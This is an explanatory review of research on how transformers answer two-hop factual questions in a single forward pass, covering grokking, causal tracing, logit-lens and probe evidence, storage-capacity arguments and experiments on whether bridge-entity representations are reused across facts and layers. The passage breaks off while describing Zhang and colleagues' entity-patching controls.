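# Representation reuse as an explanation of multi-hop reasoning in transformers

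## Two-hop questions and the three meanings of reuse

A two-hop question requires chaining two facts through an entity the question doesn't name. Suppose that Alice's son is Bob and Bob's wife is Carol. The answer to "Who is the wife of Alice's son?" is Carol, and working it out requires identifying Bob first. Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, can answer both component questions correctly and still get the combined one wrong. Representation reuse is one explanation of when they succeed. On this account, the network's internal representation of Bob must be the same wherever it arises, and in a form that the machinery for looking up facts can take as input again.

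An atomic fact is a single stored triple of head entity, relation and tail entity, such as (Alice, son, Bob). A two-hop query has the form (e1, r1, r2), such as (Alice, son, wife). Its answer, e3, follows from the facts (e1, r1, e2) and (e2, r2, e3). The unstated middle entity e2, here Bob, is the bridge entity.

Press and colleagues documented the failure in GPT-3 models in 2022 and named it the compositionality gap, according to Khandelwal and Pavlick's *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025). The gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those where it answers both hops correctly. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap is smaller in larger models but does not close. Across four tasks, it fell from 72% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 39% in the 405-billion-parameter one. Those models date from 2024, so the exact percentages may well not hold for newer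 ones.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered every single-hop question for 20 chains but only 12 of the 20 composed questions. A typical wrong answer was the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country, which suggests that the model stopped after the first hop. How the model acquired the facts also matters. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on invented facts failed to compose two of them but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other natural, a pattern that a general inability to chain facts would not produce.

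### Inside a single forward pass

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of numbers called its embedding. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state. The query (Alice, son, wife) has three positions, and the model's answer comes from the hidden state at "wife" after the last layer.

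Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "son" cannot depend on "wife". *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that this state is therefore identical whether the model is answering (Alice, son) or (Alice, son, wife). Training on the atomic fact thus shapes the same vector from which a two-hop computation would have to retrieve Bob.

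A forward pass is one trip through the stack of layers. A model that writes out its reasoning gets several passes. It can produce the word "Bob", which re-enters at the bottom of the stack as an ordinary token, so the second hop becomes a one-hop lookup. A model that answers within a single pass must start the lookup of Carol from whatever vector the middle layers hold. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, call this single-pass reasoning implicit reasoning. Representation reuse helps explain multi-hop reasoning only in this setting.

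### Reading hidden states and changing them

Researchers have two common ways to check whether a hidden state contains Bob. The logit lens reads an intermediate state as if it were the final one, by passing it through the model's output layer early:

$$p_\ell(x \mid t) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(E\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell(t))\big)_x$$

Here $h_\ell(t)$ is the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, $E$ is the matrix that turns vectors into scores for each token, and $x$ is the token of interest. If Bob gets the highest probability at the "son" position, the state contains Bob in a form that the output layer can decode. A linear probe can also detect information in directions that don't affect the output layer's scores, because it is a separate linear classifier that the researcher fits to many hidden states.

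Neither method shows that the model uses the information a researcher can read from it, a reservation that *Inside the Loop* (2026) states explicitly for probes. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, for example, the logit lens recovered the bridge entity from 92% of the relevant hidden states for one large class of facts early in training, when the model had memorised its training data but could answer almost no new two-hop queries.

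Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. The researcher replaces all or part of the state with the corresponding values from another input, then runs the rest of the computation. For example, a researcher could take the state at "son" from (Alice, son, wife), where Alice's son is Bob, and insert it at the matching position of a query about somebody else's employer. If the output changes to Bob's employer, the model is using the inserted vector as a representation of Bob. Ye and colleagues apply this reasoning in their cross-query patching.

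A second version keeps the entity fixed and changes only its origin, for example by swapping in a state for Bob that came from a different fact. The answer should then stay the same. It would also stay the same if the model ignored the patched position, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, also inserted random noise there and confirmed that performance dropped. A hidden state carries more than one entity, so replacing all of it can change other things. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, replaced only the component that a probe associates with the entity.

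To compare two hidden states directly, most of these papers use cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. It measures geometry and, like decoding, cannot show on its own whether the model uses a representation.

Grokking is generalisation that appears only after training long past the point where the model fits its training data. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reports that accuracy on the training data passed 99% after about 14,000 steps, while accuracy on new combinations of familiar facts had not exceeded 9.2%. Accuracy on the new combinations approached 100% only after roughly 50 times as many steps. An experiment that stops training early can therefore miss the mechanism.

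### The standard test bed

Nobody can be sure which facts and combinations of facts appeared in a pretrained language model's training text. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on facts about an artificial world. Ye, Zhang, Kohli and their respective colleagues adopted versions of this design.

The world has 2,000 entities and 200 relations, each with its own meaningless token. Every entity has 20 outgoing facts, each pairing a different relation with a randomly chosen tail entity, which gives 40,000 atomic facts. A random 95% of them (38,000) form the in-distribution set (I), and the remaining 2,000 form the out-of-distribution set (O). The model trains on all the atomic facts. It also trains on two-hop queries, but only those whose facts are both in I. There are usually 273,600 of these training queries, or 7.2 per I fact.

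So the model sees every fact, and the only difference is that O facts are never used in a training composition. The split is over facts, not entities, so Bob can have 19 outgoing facts in the I set and one in the O set. This gives four kinds of test query, named by the set of the first hop and then the set of the second. In this example, (Alice, son, Bob) and (Bob, wife, Carol) are I facts, while (Dana, brother, Bob) and (Bob, employer, Acme) are O facts.

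| Test | First hop | Second hop | Query | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| II | Alice's son is Bob (I) | Bob's wife is Carol (I) | (Alice, son, wife) | Carol |
| OI | Dana's brother is Bob (O) | Bob's wife is Carol (I) | (Dana, brother, wife) | Carol |
| IO | Alice's son is Bob (I) | Bob's employer is Acme (O) | (Alice, son, employer) | Acme |
| OO | Dana's brother is Bob (O) | Bob's employer is Acme (O) | (Dana, brother, employer) | Acme |

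The II test uses held-out queries. Both facts in each query appear in other training compositions, but never together. The OO test measures systematic generalisation, the ability to compose facts that do not appear in any training composition.

The query classes behind these tests differ greatly in size. There are 800,000 possible two-hop queries (40,000 first hops, each with 20 continuations), and a random 95-to-5 split should put about 722,000 of them in the II class, 38,000 each in OI and IO, and only about 2,000 in OO. Training covers a little more than a third of the II class. The OO test set in Zhang and colleagues' version has 1,987 queries, which is about as many as possible.

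Several papers, including those of Wang and colleagues and Kohli and colleagues, call the OO test simply "OOD", but *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses that label for a different test. Fu and colleagues build two separate worlds of 500 entities each, with shared relations, and train compositions in only one of them. In the standard test bed, Bob will usually have served as a bridge in some two-hop training query, even if a particular fact about him was never used in one. In the second world of *DiscoLoop*, no entity has served as a bridge in training, so the paper's OOD accuracies are not directly comparable with the OO accuracies of the other papers.

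### Three things that "reuse" can mean

The word "reuse" covers three different properties, and evidence for one of them can leave the other two open.

Context invariance means that the bridge entity's hidden states at a given layer are interchangeable, whichever fact produced them. For example, the model can identify Bob as Alice's son or as Dana's brother. If either resulting vector can replace the other in any later computation, the model has context invariance for Bob at that layer.

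Cross-layer alignment concerns how the model represents the same entity at different depths. In the one-hop query (Bob, wife), Bob enters the first layer as an embedding, whereas in (Alice, son, wife), the model produces a hidden state for Bob at an intermediate layer. The model has cross-layer alignment if that hidden state has the form that the earlier layers take as input for Bob.

Weight sharing applies to the network's parameters, not directly to the vectors that pass through it. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own parameters, so the upper layers cannot retrieve a fact stored only in the lower layers. With weight sharing, the same parameters apply at more than one depth, so the facts stored in them are available at each of those depths. Looped transformers do this by feeding the output of a block of layers back into the same block.

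To see how these come apart, picture a network whose lower half finds Bob and whose upper half finds Carol.

Suppose the lower half produces the same vector for Bob whether he comes up as Alice's son or Dana's brother, but that vector is unlike Bob's embedding, and the upper half has its own parameters, which training has fitted to such vectors. This network has context invariance but neither of the other two properties. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary eight-layer transformer is close to this case. As training went on, they could more often replace the bridge entity's state with one for the same entity from another fact without making the answer wrong. Yet the bridge entity's state after layer 5 had an average cosine similarity of −0.003 with the state after layer 1 when the same entity was given as input.

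Now suppose that "Alice's son" yields a vector matching Bob's embedding, "Dana's brother" yields something else, and the two halves still have separate parameters. The network then has cross-layer alignment for one route to Bob, but neither context invariance nor weight sharing. This is possible only because the alignment is incomplete. If every route ended exactly at Bob's embedding, the resulting states would be identical, so the network would also have context invariance. The imperfect similarities that experiments report do not guarantee context invariance, because two vectors that each have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with Bob's embedding can have one as low as 0.28 with each other.

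Finally, suppose both halves use the same parameters, but the first pass leaves Bob in a form that varies from fact to fact and does not resemble his embedding. The fact (Bob, wife, Carol) is present in the second pass, but the lookup may fail because its input is unfamiliar. Fu and colleagues found something like this in a looped transformer. After the first pass, the logit lens gave the correct bridge entity a probability of essentially 1, but the hidden state's cosine similarity to that entity's embedding was only 0.33 on the in-distribution test and 0.27 on their OOD test. The model shared weights but had weak cross-layer alignment. Their measurements do not establish whether the states were context-invariant.

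All three properties hold when a model writes out its reasoning. The word "Bob" has the same embedding whichever fact led to it, the bottom layer takes that embedding as input, and the next forward pass uses the same parameters as the last. The dispute is over how much of this a model can achieve without writing anything down.

### Rival explanations of a correct answer

A model can answer a two-hop query correctly without reuse in every one of these senses, and in two cases without any bridge entity.

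- A memorised answer is a direct stored link from the whole query (e1, r1, r2) to e3, which Wang and colleagues think is mostly what their models relied on before grokking.
- A shortcut is a statistical association between part of the query and the answer: Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a model that answers "United States" to a question about the Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year because her name and the country appeared together in training.
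- A true two-step computation can rely on duplicated storage, with one copy of a fact in the lower layers for first hops and another in the upper layers for second hops.

Duplicated storage is the hardest of these to tell apart from reuse, because it also goes through Bob and may well depend on context invariance to do so. It differs from reuse in that no single stored fact serves both steps.

The test bed separates most of these possibilities. Memorised answers don't help on any of the four tests because every test query is new, and shortcuts have few patterns to rely on because the facts are random. A model with duplicated storage can pass the II test, and the OI test too if its states for Bob are interchangeable. It should fail on IO and OO, where the second hop needs a fact that no training composition required the upper layers to store.

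## How a two-step circuit replaces memorised answers

Wang and colleagues studied how two-hop reasoning develops in a small transformer by examining what changes inside it between fitting its training queries and, much later, being able to answer new ones. They used a GPT-2-style model with 8 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and hidden states of 768 numbers. They concluded that the model first stores the answer to each training query separately. Later it comes to rely on a circuit, a chain of internal states that each affect the next, which performs the two hops in sequence.

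### Tracing the circuit

To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the prediction depends on each hidden state. Their version of activation patching, which they call causal tracing, has three steps.

1. Run the model on a query such as (Alice, son, wife) and record every hidden state. The answer is Carol.
2. Replace one input token with another of the same type, chosen so that the answer changes, and record the states again. For a state at the "son" position, the replacement might turn "son" into "neighbour".
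3. Run the original query again, but overwrite the one state of interest with its counterpart from the second run. Let the remaining layers finish and check whether the top answer is still Carol.

The causal strength of that state is the share of examples in which the answer changes. Wang and colleagues computed it on 300 training queries, in a model trained on 9 compositions per I fact. Training queries are useful here because the model answers them correctly throughout grokking, so a change in causal strength reflects a change in method rather than accuracy.

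The measure counts any change in the prediction from Carol to another answer, even if the new answer isn't the neighbour's wife. So it shows that the prediction depends on the state, but not that the upper layers treat the state as a particular person.

After grokking, the important states are at the input, after layer 5 and at the output. The first five layers look up Alice's son, and the logit lens decodes the state at the "son" position as Bob. At the final position, "wife", the state after layer 5 still decodes as "wife", and changing "Alice" or "son" in the input doesn't affect it, so the model apparently hasn't begun computing the answer there. Layers 6 to 8 then combine Bob with "wife" to produce Carol.

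Zhang and colleagues found the same division between layers in their own eight-layer model by blocking attention in three consecutive layers at a time. When they stopped the final position from attending to the first relation in layers 6 to 8, two-hop accuracy fell to nearly zero. Blocking the same connection in the lower layers made almost no difference. This experiment is good independent evidence for the order of events because it interferes directly with the flow of information and doesn't depend on the logit lens.

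### What changes during grokking

In Wang and colleagues' main run, with 7.2 compositions per I fact, the model took about 23 passes through the training data to fit it, but more than 1,100 to answer nearly all unseen II queries.

In that interval, the causal strength of the layer-5 state at the "son" position grew from a very weak level when the model had just fitted its training data. "Wife" also rose in the logit lens ranking for the layer-5 state at the "wife" position, which suggests that the model increasingly left the second relation for the upper layers to process. Bob, by contrast, was already prominent at the "son" position when grokking began.

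The state at "son" is the same in the one-hop and two-hop queries, so a model that knows the atomic fact will show Bob there even if it answers the two-hop query from memory. Bob's early appearance therefore doesn't show that the model is reasoning in two steps. Early on, that state had no substantial effect on the answer. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was still relying on memorised answers, and they infer that grokking consists of building the second hop in the upper layers.

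At Zhang and colleagues' earliest checkpoint, 3,000 steps, the answer already had a significant probability but the bridge entity was not yet clearly formed. This differs a little from Wang and colleagues' finding, but the two may be compatible. Wang and colleagues tracked the bridge entity's rank among all tokens, while Zhang and colleagues tracked its probability, and a token can rank near the top with a modest probability. The 3,000-step result also strengthens the case for early memorisation, because an answer that is readable before its intermediate step probably doesn't depend on that step.

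### Why two copies can cost less than a list of answers

It isn't obvious why a model would change its method after it has already fitted its training data. Wang and colleagues explain the switch by counting the facts each method has to store.

A model that memorises must store the 40,000 atomic facts and all 273,600 training compositions, 313,600 items in total. The two-step circuit stores the 40,000 atomic facts in its lower layers and a second copy in its upper layers of every fact that occurs as a second hop in training. Wang and colleagues give an upper limit of twice the number of atomic facts, or 80,000, but only the 38,000 I facts occur as second hops, so 78,000 is enough. Both totals are about a quarter of what memorisation requires.

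The gap depends on the ratio of training compositions to I facts. Each extra composition adds an answer to memorise but does not raise the circuit's upper limit. The counts below show the gap at several ratios that Wang and colleagues used.

| Training compositions per I fact | Items stored by memorising | Most the circuit needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.4 | 245,200 | 80,000 |
| 7.2 | 313,600 | 80,000 |
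| 9.0 | 382,000 | 80,000 |
| 18.0 | 724,000 | 80,000 |

The number of stored facts matters because of weight decay, a standard training rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Once the model fits its data, the training error barely changes the parameters, but weight decay keeps shrinking them. This favours whichever solution fits the data with smaller weights, and Wang and colleagues argue that this is the one that stores fewer facts. They also argue that gradient-based training itself tends to settle on simpler solutions. On this account, the model memorises first because memorising is faster to learn, and the circuit gradually takes over because it needs smaller weights.

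Several experiments fit this explanation. A higher ratio of compositions to I facts made generalisation faster, and at a ratio of 18 the model reached 96.7% on unseen II queries before it had finished fitting its training data. The stronger the weight decay, the sooner the model grokked. When the number of entities changed but the ratio stayed at 9, the lag between fitting and generalising, measured in passes through the data, stayed roughly constant. This result counts against earlier accounts in which grokking begins above some critical amount of data. The storage count predicts it, because both totals grow in proportion.

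The evidence is indirect. The number of facts is a proxy for complexity, and none of these experiments measures what either method requires in weights. The effect of the ratio also has a competing explanation. At 18 compositions per I fact, each fact occurs as a second hop about 18 times in the training set, compared with about 7 times in the main run, and the extra examples alone could make the upper layers learn faster. The weight-decay result is harder to explain that way.

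The circuit is a real two-step computation, so it rules out pure memorisation as the account of the grokked model. But it relies on duplicated storage, so the storage count doesn't support representation reuse in the full sense. The duplication also explains why the model fails on second-hop facts that it has seen only in isolation. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) reports that a standard transformer learned to compose isolated facts once it had also seen all the atomic facts in the second-hop position, which fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues had some success on the OO test when they made the lower and upper layers share parameters, and they didn't see this difficulty in a comparison task where the model looks up both facts side by side.

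### Inferring the method from storage capacity

The storage count also suggests a way to tell which method a model uses without looking inside it. If each fact takes up a predictable amount of space, the model size needed to learn a dataset should indicate how many times the model stores each fact.

Wang and colleagues' model had ample room to memorise every answer, so a shortage of space cannot explain its shift to the circuit. A GPT-2-style network of the same shape has about 57 million parameters in its layers. Earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li put the capacity of well-trained transformers at about 2 bits per parameter, which would give the model more than 100 million bits. Memorising all 313,600 answers takes about 3.4 million bits, at 11 bits each to pick one entity out of 2,000.

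In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) created this shortage in practice by training much smaller transformers, with 250,000 to 15 million parameters, on fictional profiles of 1,000 to 250,000 people. Each person had 17 relations to other randomly chosen people and 4 other properties, such as a birth city and an employer. The training data presented every fact as a one-hop question in templated English, with ten two-hop questions for each one-hop question. Training continued until the error had almost stopped falling, typically after about 10 million steps.

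The authors compared three ways of storing what the two-hop questions require. Let $F$ be the number of bits needed to record every fact once, and $A$ the number needed to record which names occur. Then the totals are:

$$E_{\text{once}} = A + F, \qquad E_{\text{twice}} = A + 2F, \qquad E_{\text{list}} = A + |R|\,F$$

The first formula describes a model that uses a single store of facts twice. The second describes a model that stores the facts twice, and the third describes one that stores a separate entry for every two-hop question. Here $|R|$, the number of relations that can serve as a first hop, is 17.

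If we ignore the four extra properties, each relation among 10,000 people takes about 13.3 bits and each name about 38.5 bits. The three totals are roughly 2.6 million, 4.9 million and 39 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model would need about 1.3 million, 2.5 million or 19 million parameters.

Johnston and colleagues estimated how much a trained model had stored by subtracting the bits of error remaining in its answers from the total for a given storage scheme. The estimate depends on the assumed scheme, so they checked which one gave a result close to the known capacity. For two-hop questions that the models answered directly, duplicated storage fitted far better than either alternative. When the models wrote out the intermediate person first, the estimates approached the amount expected if they stored each fact only once.

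This is supporting evidence more than proof. The method tests the assumed storage scheme and capacity figure together, and the capacity figure did not replicate cleanly. The one-hop models in the main experiments reached about 1.6 bits per parameter. The measured curves also bent in ways that a fixed capacity doesn't predict, and 12-layer models gave less consistent results than 4-layer ones.

Johnston and colleagues also trained a separate set of models that did memorise the answers. They cut the number of relations from 17 to 4 but kept ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question. This left only four times as many distinct two-hop questions as one-hop questions, so each two-hop question came up 2.5 times as often as each one-hop question, compared with about 0.6 times as often with 17 relations. These models barely learned the one-hop facts, their capacity matched the list of separate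 answers, and they could not answer any type of held-out question. Johnston and colleagues think the models fill up with two-hop answers and then cannot free the space to learn the facts, even though composing would serve them better in the end. If that is right, training may not find the circuit even though it is more efficient.

The probe results conflicted with all this. Johnston and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the bridge entity from hidden states. A probe with no information would have a loss of 6.47, and lower is better. At the third of four layers, their probe with access to all the relevant positions did better on a memorising model of 890,000 parameters (5.14) than on an apparently composing model of the same size (5.76). In the largest composing model, at the last layer's relation position, the loss was 3.81 for the bridge entity and 3.82 for an arbitrary relation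 of the first person, so the probes were finding hardly anything specific to the question.

Results on held-out questions agreed with the capacity estimates. The models that answered directly could handle new combinations of facts when both facts had appeared in the right positions in other two-hop questions. They failed whenever some component, such as a particular fact in the first-hop position, was missing from all two-hop training questions. The first-hop failure is more severe than in Zhang and colleagues' work, where the model eventually exceeded 80% on the OI test.

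The format of the questions may explain both the weak probes and the stricter failure. In Wang and colleagues' data, "Bob" comes immediately after "son", so one-hop training puts Bob in the same state that the two-hop query passes through. In Johnston and colleagues' templates, the one-hop answer comes after a question mark, where a two-hop question has a possessive. One-hop training therefore never forces the bridge entity into a position that the two questions share. The clear layer-5 bridge in the standard test bed could partly result from the format of its facts.

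### Answers packed into the entity embedding

Wang and colleagues assume in their count that the layers store the facts. The embedding of "Alice" may instead already contain the answers to questions about her, including two-hop questions, so that the network only has to pick one out.

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical construction for one-hop recall. An entity's embedding holds a code for the answer to each of its relations, and the feed-forward part of the layer selects the code for the relation in question. Experiments on one-layer models with 4,096 entities support this idea. With 16 relations, 128 numbers per embedding were enough when the embeddings were trained, but embeddings frozen at random values needed 512. The researchers then froze the trained network, generated new random facts and calculated new entity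 embeddings to encode them. The network answered a substantial share of the new questions without retraining, which it could not have done if its layers had stored the old facts.

For longer questions, the embedding can hold a tree of answers. Alice's embedding would include a branch for "son", containing separate codes for the answers to "son, wife", "son, employer" and so on. Each layer uses one relation to discard the branches that no longer apply, so the model reaches Carol, the son's wife, without identifying the son, Bob.

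The price grows exponentially with the number of hops. For $N$ entities, $R$ relations and $k$ hops, the construction needs an embedding dimension of

$$d = O(R^k \log N + k)$$

In the standard test bed, each entity has 20 relations and so 400 two-hop answers. At 11 bits each, the formula suggests about 4,400 dimensions before constant factors, compared with 768 in Wang and colleagues' model. Ravfogel and colleagues' alternative construction keeps the embeddings small but puts a complete lookup table into each of $k$ layers, which again duplicates storage. They also prove a lower bound showing that a model that answers in a single pass cannot keep both its embeddings and its layers small. A model that writes out the intermediate entities avoids this problem because it can fetch a new embedding at every step.

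Causal tracing alone would not rule out that the grokked model uses packed answers. Once the network has read "son", a packed state at that position would contain only the branch for Alice's son, so overwriting it would change the answer even if no representation of Bob were involved. The model's success on II queries it has never seen is better evidence against packing. Because the facts are random, training provides no basis for storing Carol in Alice's embedding under "son, wife" unless something has already composed the two facts. Packing is a way of storing memorised answers, so it cannot extend to new combinations.

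Ravfogel and colleagues' multi-hop experiments don't show which method a deeper network would use. They used a one-layer model with 2,048 entities, and its accuracy fell sharply with more hops and relations when it didn't write out intermediate steps. The demands of packing predict this drop, but a single layer also leaves no room for a second lookup.

Real facts are less random than the test bed's facts, which makes packed answers more plausible for pretrained models. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined questions that the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered correctly. The logit lens clearly showed the English antonym as an intermediate result when the model had to give the Spanish translation of a word's antonym, but it never showed the director when the model had to give the birth year of a film's director. A second decoding method gave similar results.

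For each task, the researchers then looked for a single shift that would map the embedding of the question's subject to the output vector for its answer. Tasks where such a shift fitted better showed a weaker trace of the intermediate entity ($r^2 = 0.65$ across 12 tasks). One shift for a whole task is much simpler than a tree of separate answers, and the result is only a correlation. Still, it suggests that pretrained embeddings can carry a good deal of information about two-hop answers. If so, a model may answer correctly with little or no use of the intermediate entity.

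## Whether an entity looks the same whichever fact produced it

The upper layers of the two-step circuit find Carol by combining "wife" with a hidden state for Bob, and training fits these layers to particular versions of that state. In the standard test bed, about 20 facts lead to Bob, and on average 19 of them are I facts. The training queries pair the second hop (Bob, wife, Carol) with only about 7 of those 19. An II test query reaches Bob through one of the other 12 or so, while an OI query reaches him through a fact that no training query combined with another fact.

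Both tests therefore depend on context invariance. If Bob's state as Alice's son differs from his state as Dana's brother, a lookup trained on one may fail on the other. The upper layers could learn a separate lookup for each state, but that would help only with states covered in training. The states need to match only in the information the upper layers use.

### Three stages of learning

Ye and colleagues trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style model on the standard test bed for up to three weeks. The model first memorised its training data and then grokked the II queries, as Wang and colleagues' model had. It then learned to answer OI queries in a third, slower stage. It failed throughout training on queries whose second hop was an O fact.

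They then changed the training data to see what the II stage requires. A model trained only on two-hop queries, with no atomic facts, still learned to pass the II test. The training data never stated that Bob is Alice's son, so the model must have grouped the different routes to Bob by the answers they share. If Alice's son and somebody's boss have the same wife and the same employer, one representation can serve for both. Adding the I facts made II accuracy rise much sooner.

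Ye and colleagues attribute the speed-up to the hidden state at "son", which the fact and the query share. Training on the fact pushes that state towards a region that decodes as Bob, which limits where the two-hop computation can place it. To check this, they removed some I facts, such as (Alice, son, Bob), but kept other facts that end in Bob and the two-hop queries that pass through the removed facts. The model began to answer the removed facts correctly as II accuracy rose. This is good evidence of convergence, because only a resemblance to other states for Bob could have made the state for "Alice's son" decode as Bob.

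### A decodable state may still be unusable

One might expect the second hop to work from a state that decodes as Bob. To test this, Ye and colleagues applied the logit lens directly to the layer-5 state at the first relation. They also inserted that state into a randomly chosen query, let the remaining layers process it and decoded the result. The table gives the percentage of states that decoded as the correct bridge entity.

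| Source of the state | Method | Memorisation stage | II stage | OI stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I facts | Direct | 92.1 | 98.8 | 99.9 |
| O facts | Direct | 67.7 | 81.3 | 99.8 |
| I facts | After remaining layers | 97.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| O facts | After remaining layers | 83.7 | 98.6 | 99.7 |

The model failed the OI test even in the II stage, when the remaining layers turned 98.6% of the states from O facts into the right name.

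Ye and colleagues conclude that there is no significant gap in decodability between I and O facts at the II stage, but this holds only for the second method. Direct decoding shows a gap of 17.5 percentage points, so weaker encoding could explain some of the OI failures. It can't explain most of them, because four in five of the states from O facts already decoded correctly.

The mismatch can arise because many different vectors decode as Bob, and the second-hop lookup has been fitted to only some of them. To decode as Bob, a state only has to give Bob a higher score than every other token.

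A state can also be usable without being decodable. In another run, Ye and colleagues removed all the I facts and kept the O facts and the two-hop training queries. Early on, the model answered some of the missing I facts correctly, as it would if its two-hop states decoded as the bridge entity. That accuracy then fell while II accuracy kept rising, so the model was composing facts through states that the output layer could no longer decode.

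OI accuracy stayed near chance with the same combination of training data. The two results are consistent because training on the O facts produces states that decode as Bob, the two-hop queries produce states in some other form, and without I facts nothing links the two forms. On this reading, decodability matters in the standard test bed mainly because the I facts make it part of the common format.

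### Measuring the clusters

Ye and colleagues next asked whether the states for one entity lie close together. To choose which states to compare, they ran their cross-query patching at every layer and position. The patching worked mainly at the first relation in the middle layers, and hardly at all during memorisation, so they used the layer-5 state at the first relation as the representation of the bridge entity.

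For an entity $b$, let $S_b$ be the set of these states that I facts produce, $T_b$ the set that O facts produce, and $c_b$ the average of the states in $S_b$. The two scores are:

$$\text{cohesion}(b) = \frac{1}{|S_b|}\sum_{h \in S_b}\cos(h, c_b), \qquad \text{alignment}(b) = \frac{1}{|T_b|}\sum_{h \in T_b}\cos(h, c_b)$$

Cohesion is high when the states from I facts point in similar directions. Alignment is high when the states from O facts point the same way as the average of the states from I facts. Averaged over all entities, cohesion rose along with II accuracy, and alignment rose later, along with OI accuracy.

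The trend is more informative than the level because each state in $S_b$ contributes to the average it is compared with. Even 19 vectors at right angles to one another would have a cohesion of 0.23. Neither score compares different entities, so both would rise if all the model's hidden states drifted in one direction. A measurement by Zhang and colleagues in a similar model makes a general drift unlikely. They averaged the states for each entity and compared the averages for different entities, grouping the pairs by how many outgoing relations they shared. The similarity stayed around zero.

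The similarity increased when two entities shared more answers, incoming relations or source entities. Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign that the representations reflect the structure of the network of facts. But the effect of shared incoming relations and source entities might instead arise because each state keeps a trace of the fact that produced it. Two averages built from similar facts would share those traces. If so, the states for Bob are similar but still depend partly on which fact produced them.

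Clustering alone doesn't enable the model to complete the second hop. Ye and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 on the same data and found that II accuracy did not closely follow cohesion. They infer that the larger model formed consistent states early and then needed more training to learn to use them. OI accuracy in that model fluctuated a lot, and so did alignment, in step with it. One would expect this if the second hop was already in place and only the state was missing.

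They also extended the test bed to three hops, with 1,000 entities, 8,000 I facts, 2,000 O facts and 120,000 training queries. A three-hop query has two unstated entities. The model's state for the first appeared at the first relation after layer 5, and its state for the second appeared at the second relation after layer 6. Of the eight combinations of I and O facts, the model learned only the one with three I facts and the one whose only O fact came first. Alignment for the first unstated entity again closely followed accuracy on queries that began with an O fact. The evidence on cohesion is less clear, because the paper describes it in one place as rising with accuracy and in another as levelling off early while accuracy was still climbing.

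Ye and colleagues call the success on OI queries illusory. In their view, the model hasn't learned to use O facts in compositions, and the states those facts produce just happen to fall into clusters formed by the I facts. This seems too harsh, because if a lookup trained on some routes to Bob also works for a route that was not in its training, that is context invariance, however the states came to match.

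### The second hop needs its own practice

The upper layers receive a consistent state for Bob, but they still have to learn that this state and "wife" lead to Carol. They appear to learn this separately for each fact. Ye and colleagues removed every training query that used any of a chosen subset of facts as the second hop, but kept those facts as first hops. The model then failed II test queries that needed those facts as the second hop, and its accuracy on other queries didn't change. The result was the same when the training data also included all the atomic facts.

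At a checkpoint partway through training, II accuracy was also higher for second-hop facts that had appeared in that role more often.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result for GPT-2 models trained from scratch on English biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of whom had a friend and an enemy. For some of these people, the exposed group, the training text also contained two-hop statements, such as the birthday of a person's friend. The researchers tried nine ways of adding to the training text. With the best one, the model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people from the exposed group. For everyone else, it correctly answered 82% of one-hop questions but 1% of two-hop questions.

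This result supports the need for exposure but can't show which hop needs it. Friends and enemies always came from the same group, so for an unexposed person neither hop had been used in a composition before. The 76% may also include memorised answers, since the training text had stated two-hop facts about the exposed people and the questions were new only at the fine-tuning stage.

A model can be exposed to a fact as a second hop without seeing it in a two-hop query. Venuto and Venuto presented single facts in a three-token format, with a meaningless placeholder where "Alice" would be, "Bob" in the position of "son", and "wife" in its usual place. In a small world of 200 entities and 20 relations, this was enough for the model to compose two O facts, as long as the I facts also appeared in the new format. The model failed when only the O facts appeared in that format, and partly succeeded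 when only some of the O facts did. It also failed when training included no two-hop queries. In the full-size world, accuracy was still below 100% at the end of training.

Venuto and Venuto suggest that the I facts link the new format to the compositions the model already learned. So the requirement that Ye and colleagues found seems to be about the role a fact plays in the input, and a two-hop query is one way to give a fact that role.

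### Swapping one Bob for another

Zhang and colleagues tested directly whether the upper layers treat two states for Bob as the same, in an experiment they call entity patching. It works as follows for the training query (Alice, son, wife):

1. Choose another atomic fact that ends in Bob, such as (Dana, brother, Bob).
2. Run the model on "Dana, brother" and save the layer-5 state at "brother".
3. Run the model on the original query, but overwrite the layer-5 state at "son" with the saved state.
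4. Let layers 6 to 8 finish, and count the patch as successful if the answer is still Carol.

Zhang and colleagues did this throughout training, with replacement states from I facts and from O facts. They used two controls because a patch could appear to succeed for reasons unrelated to Bob.

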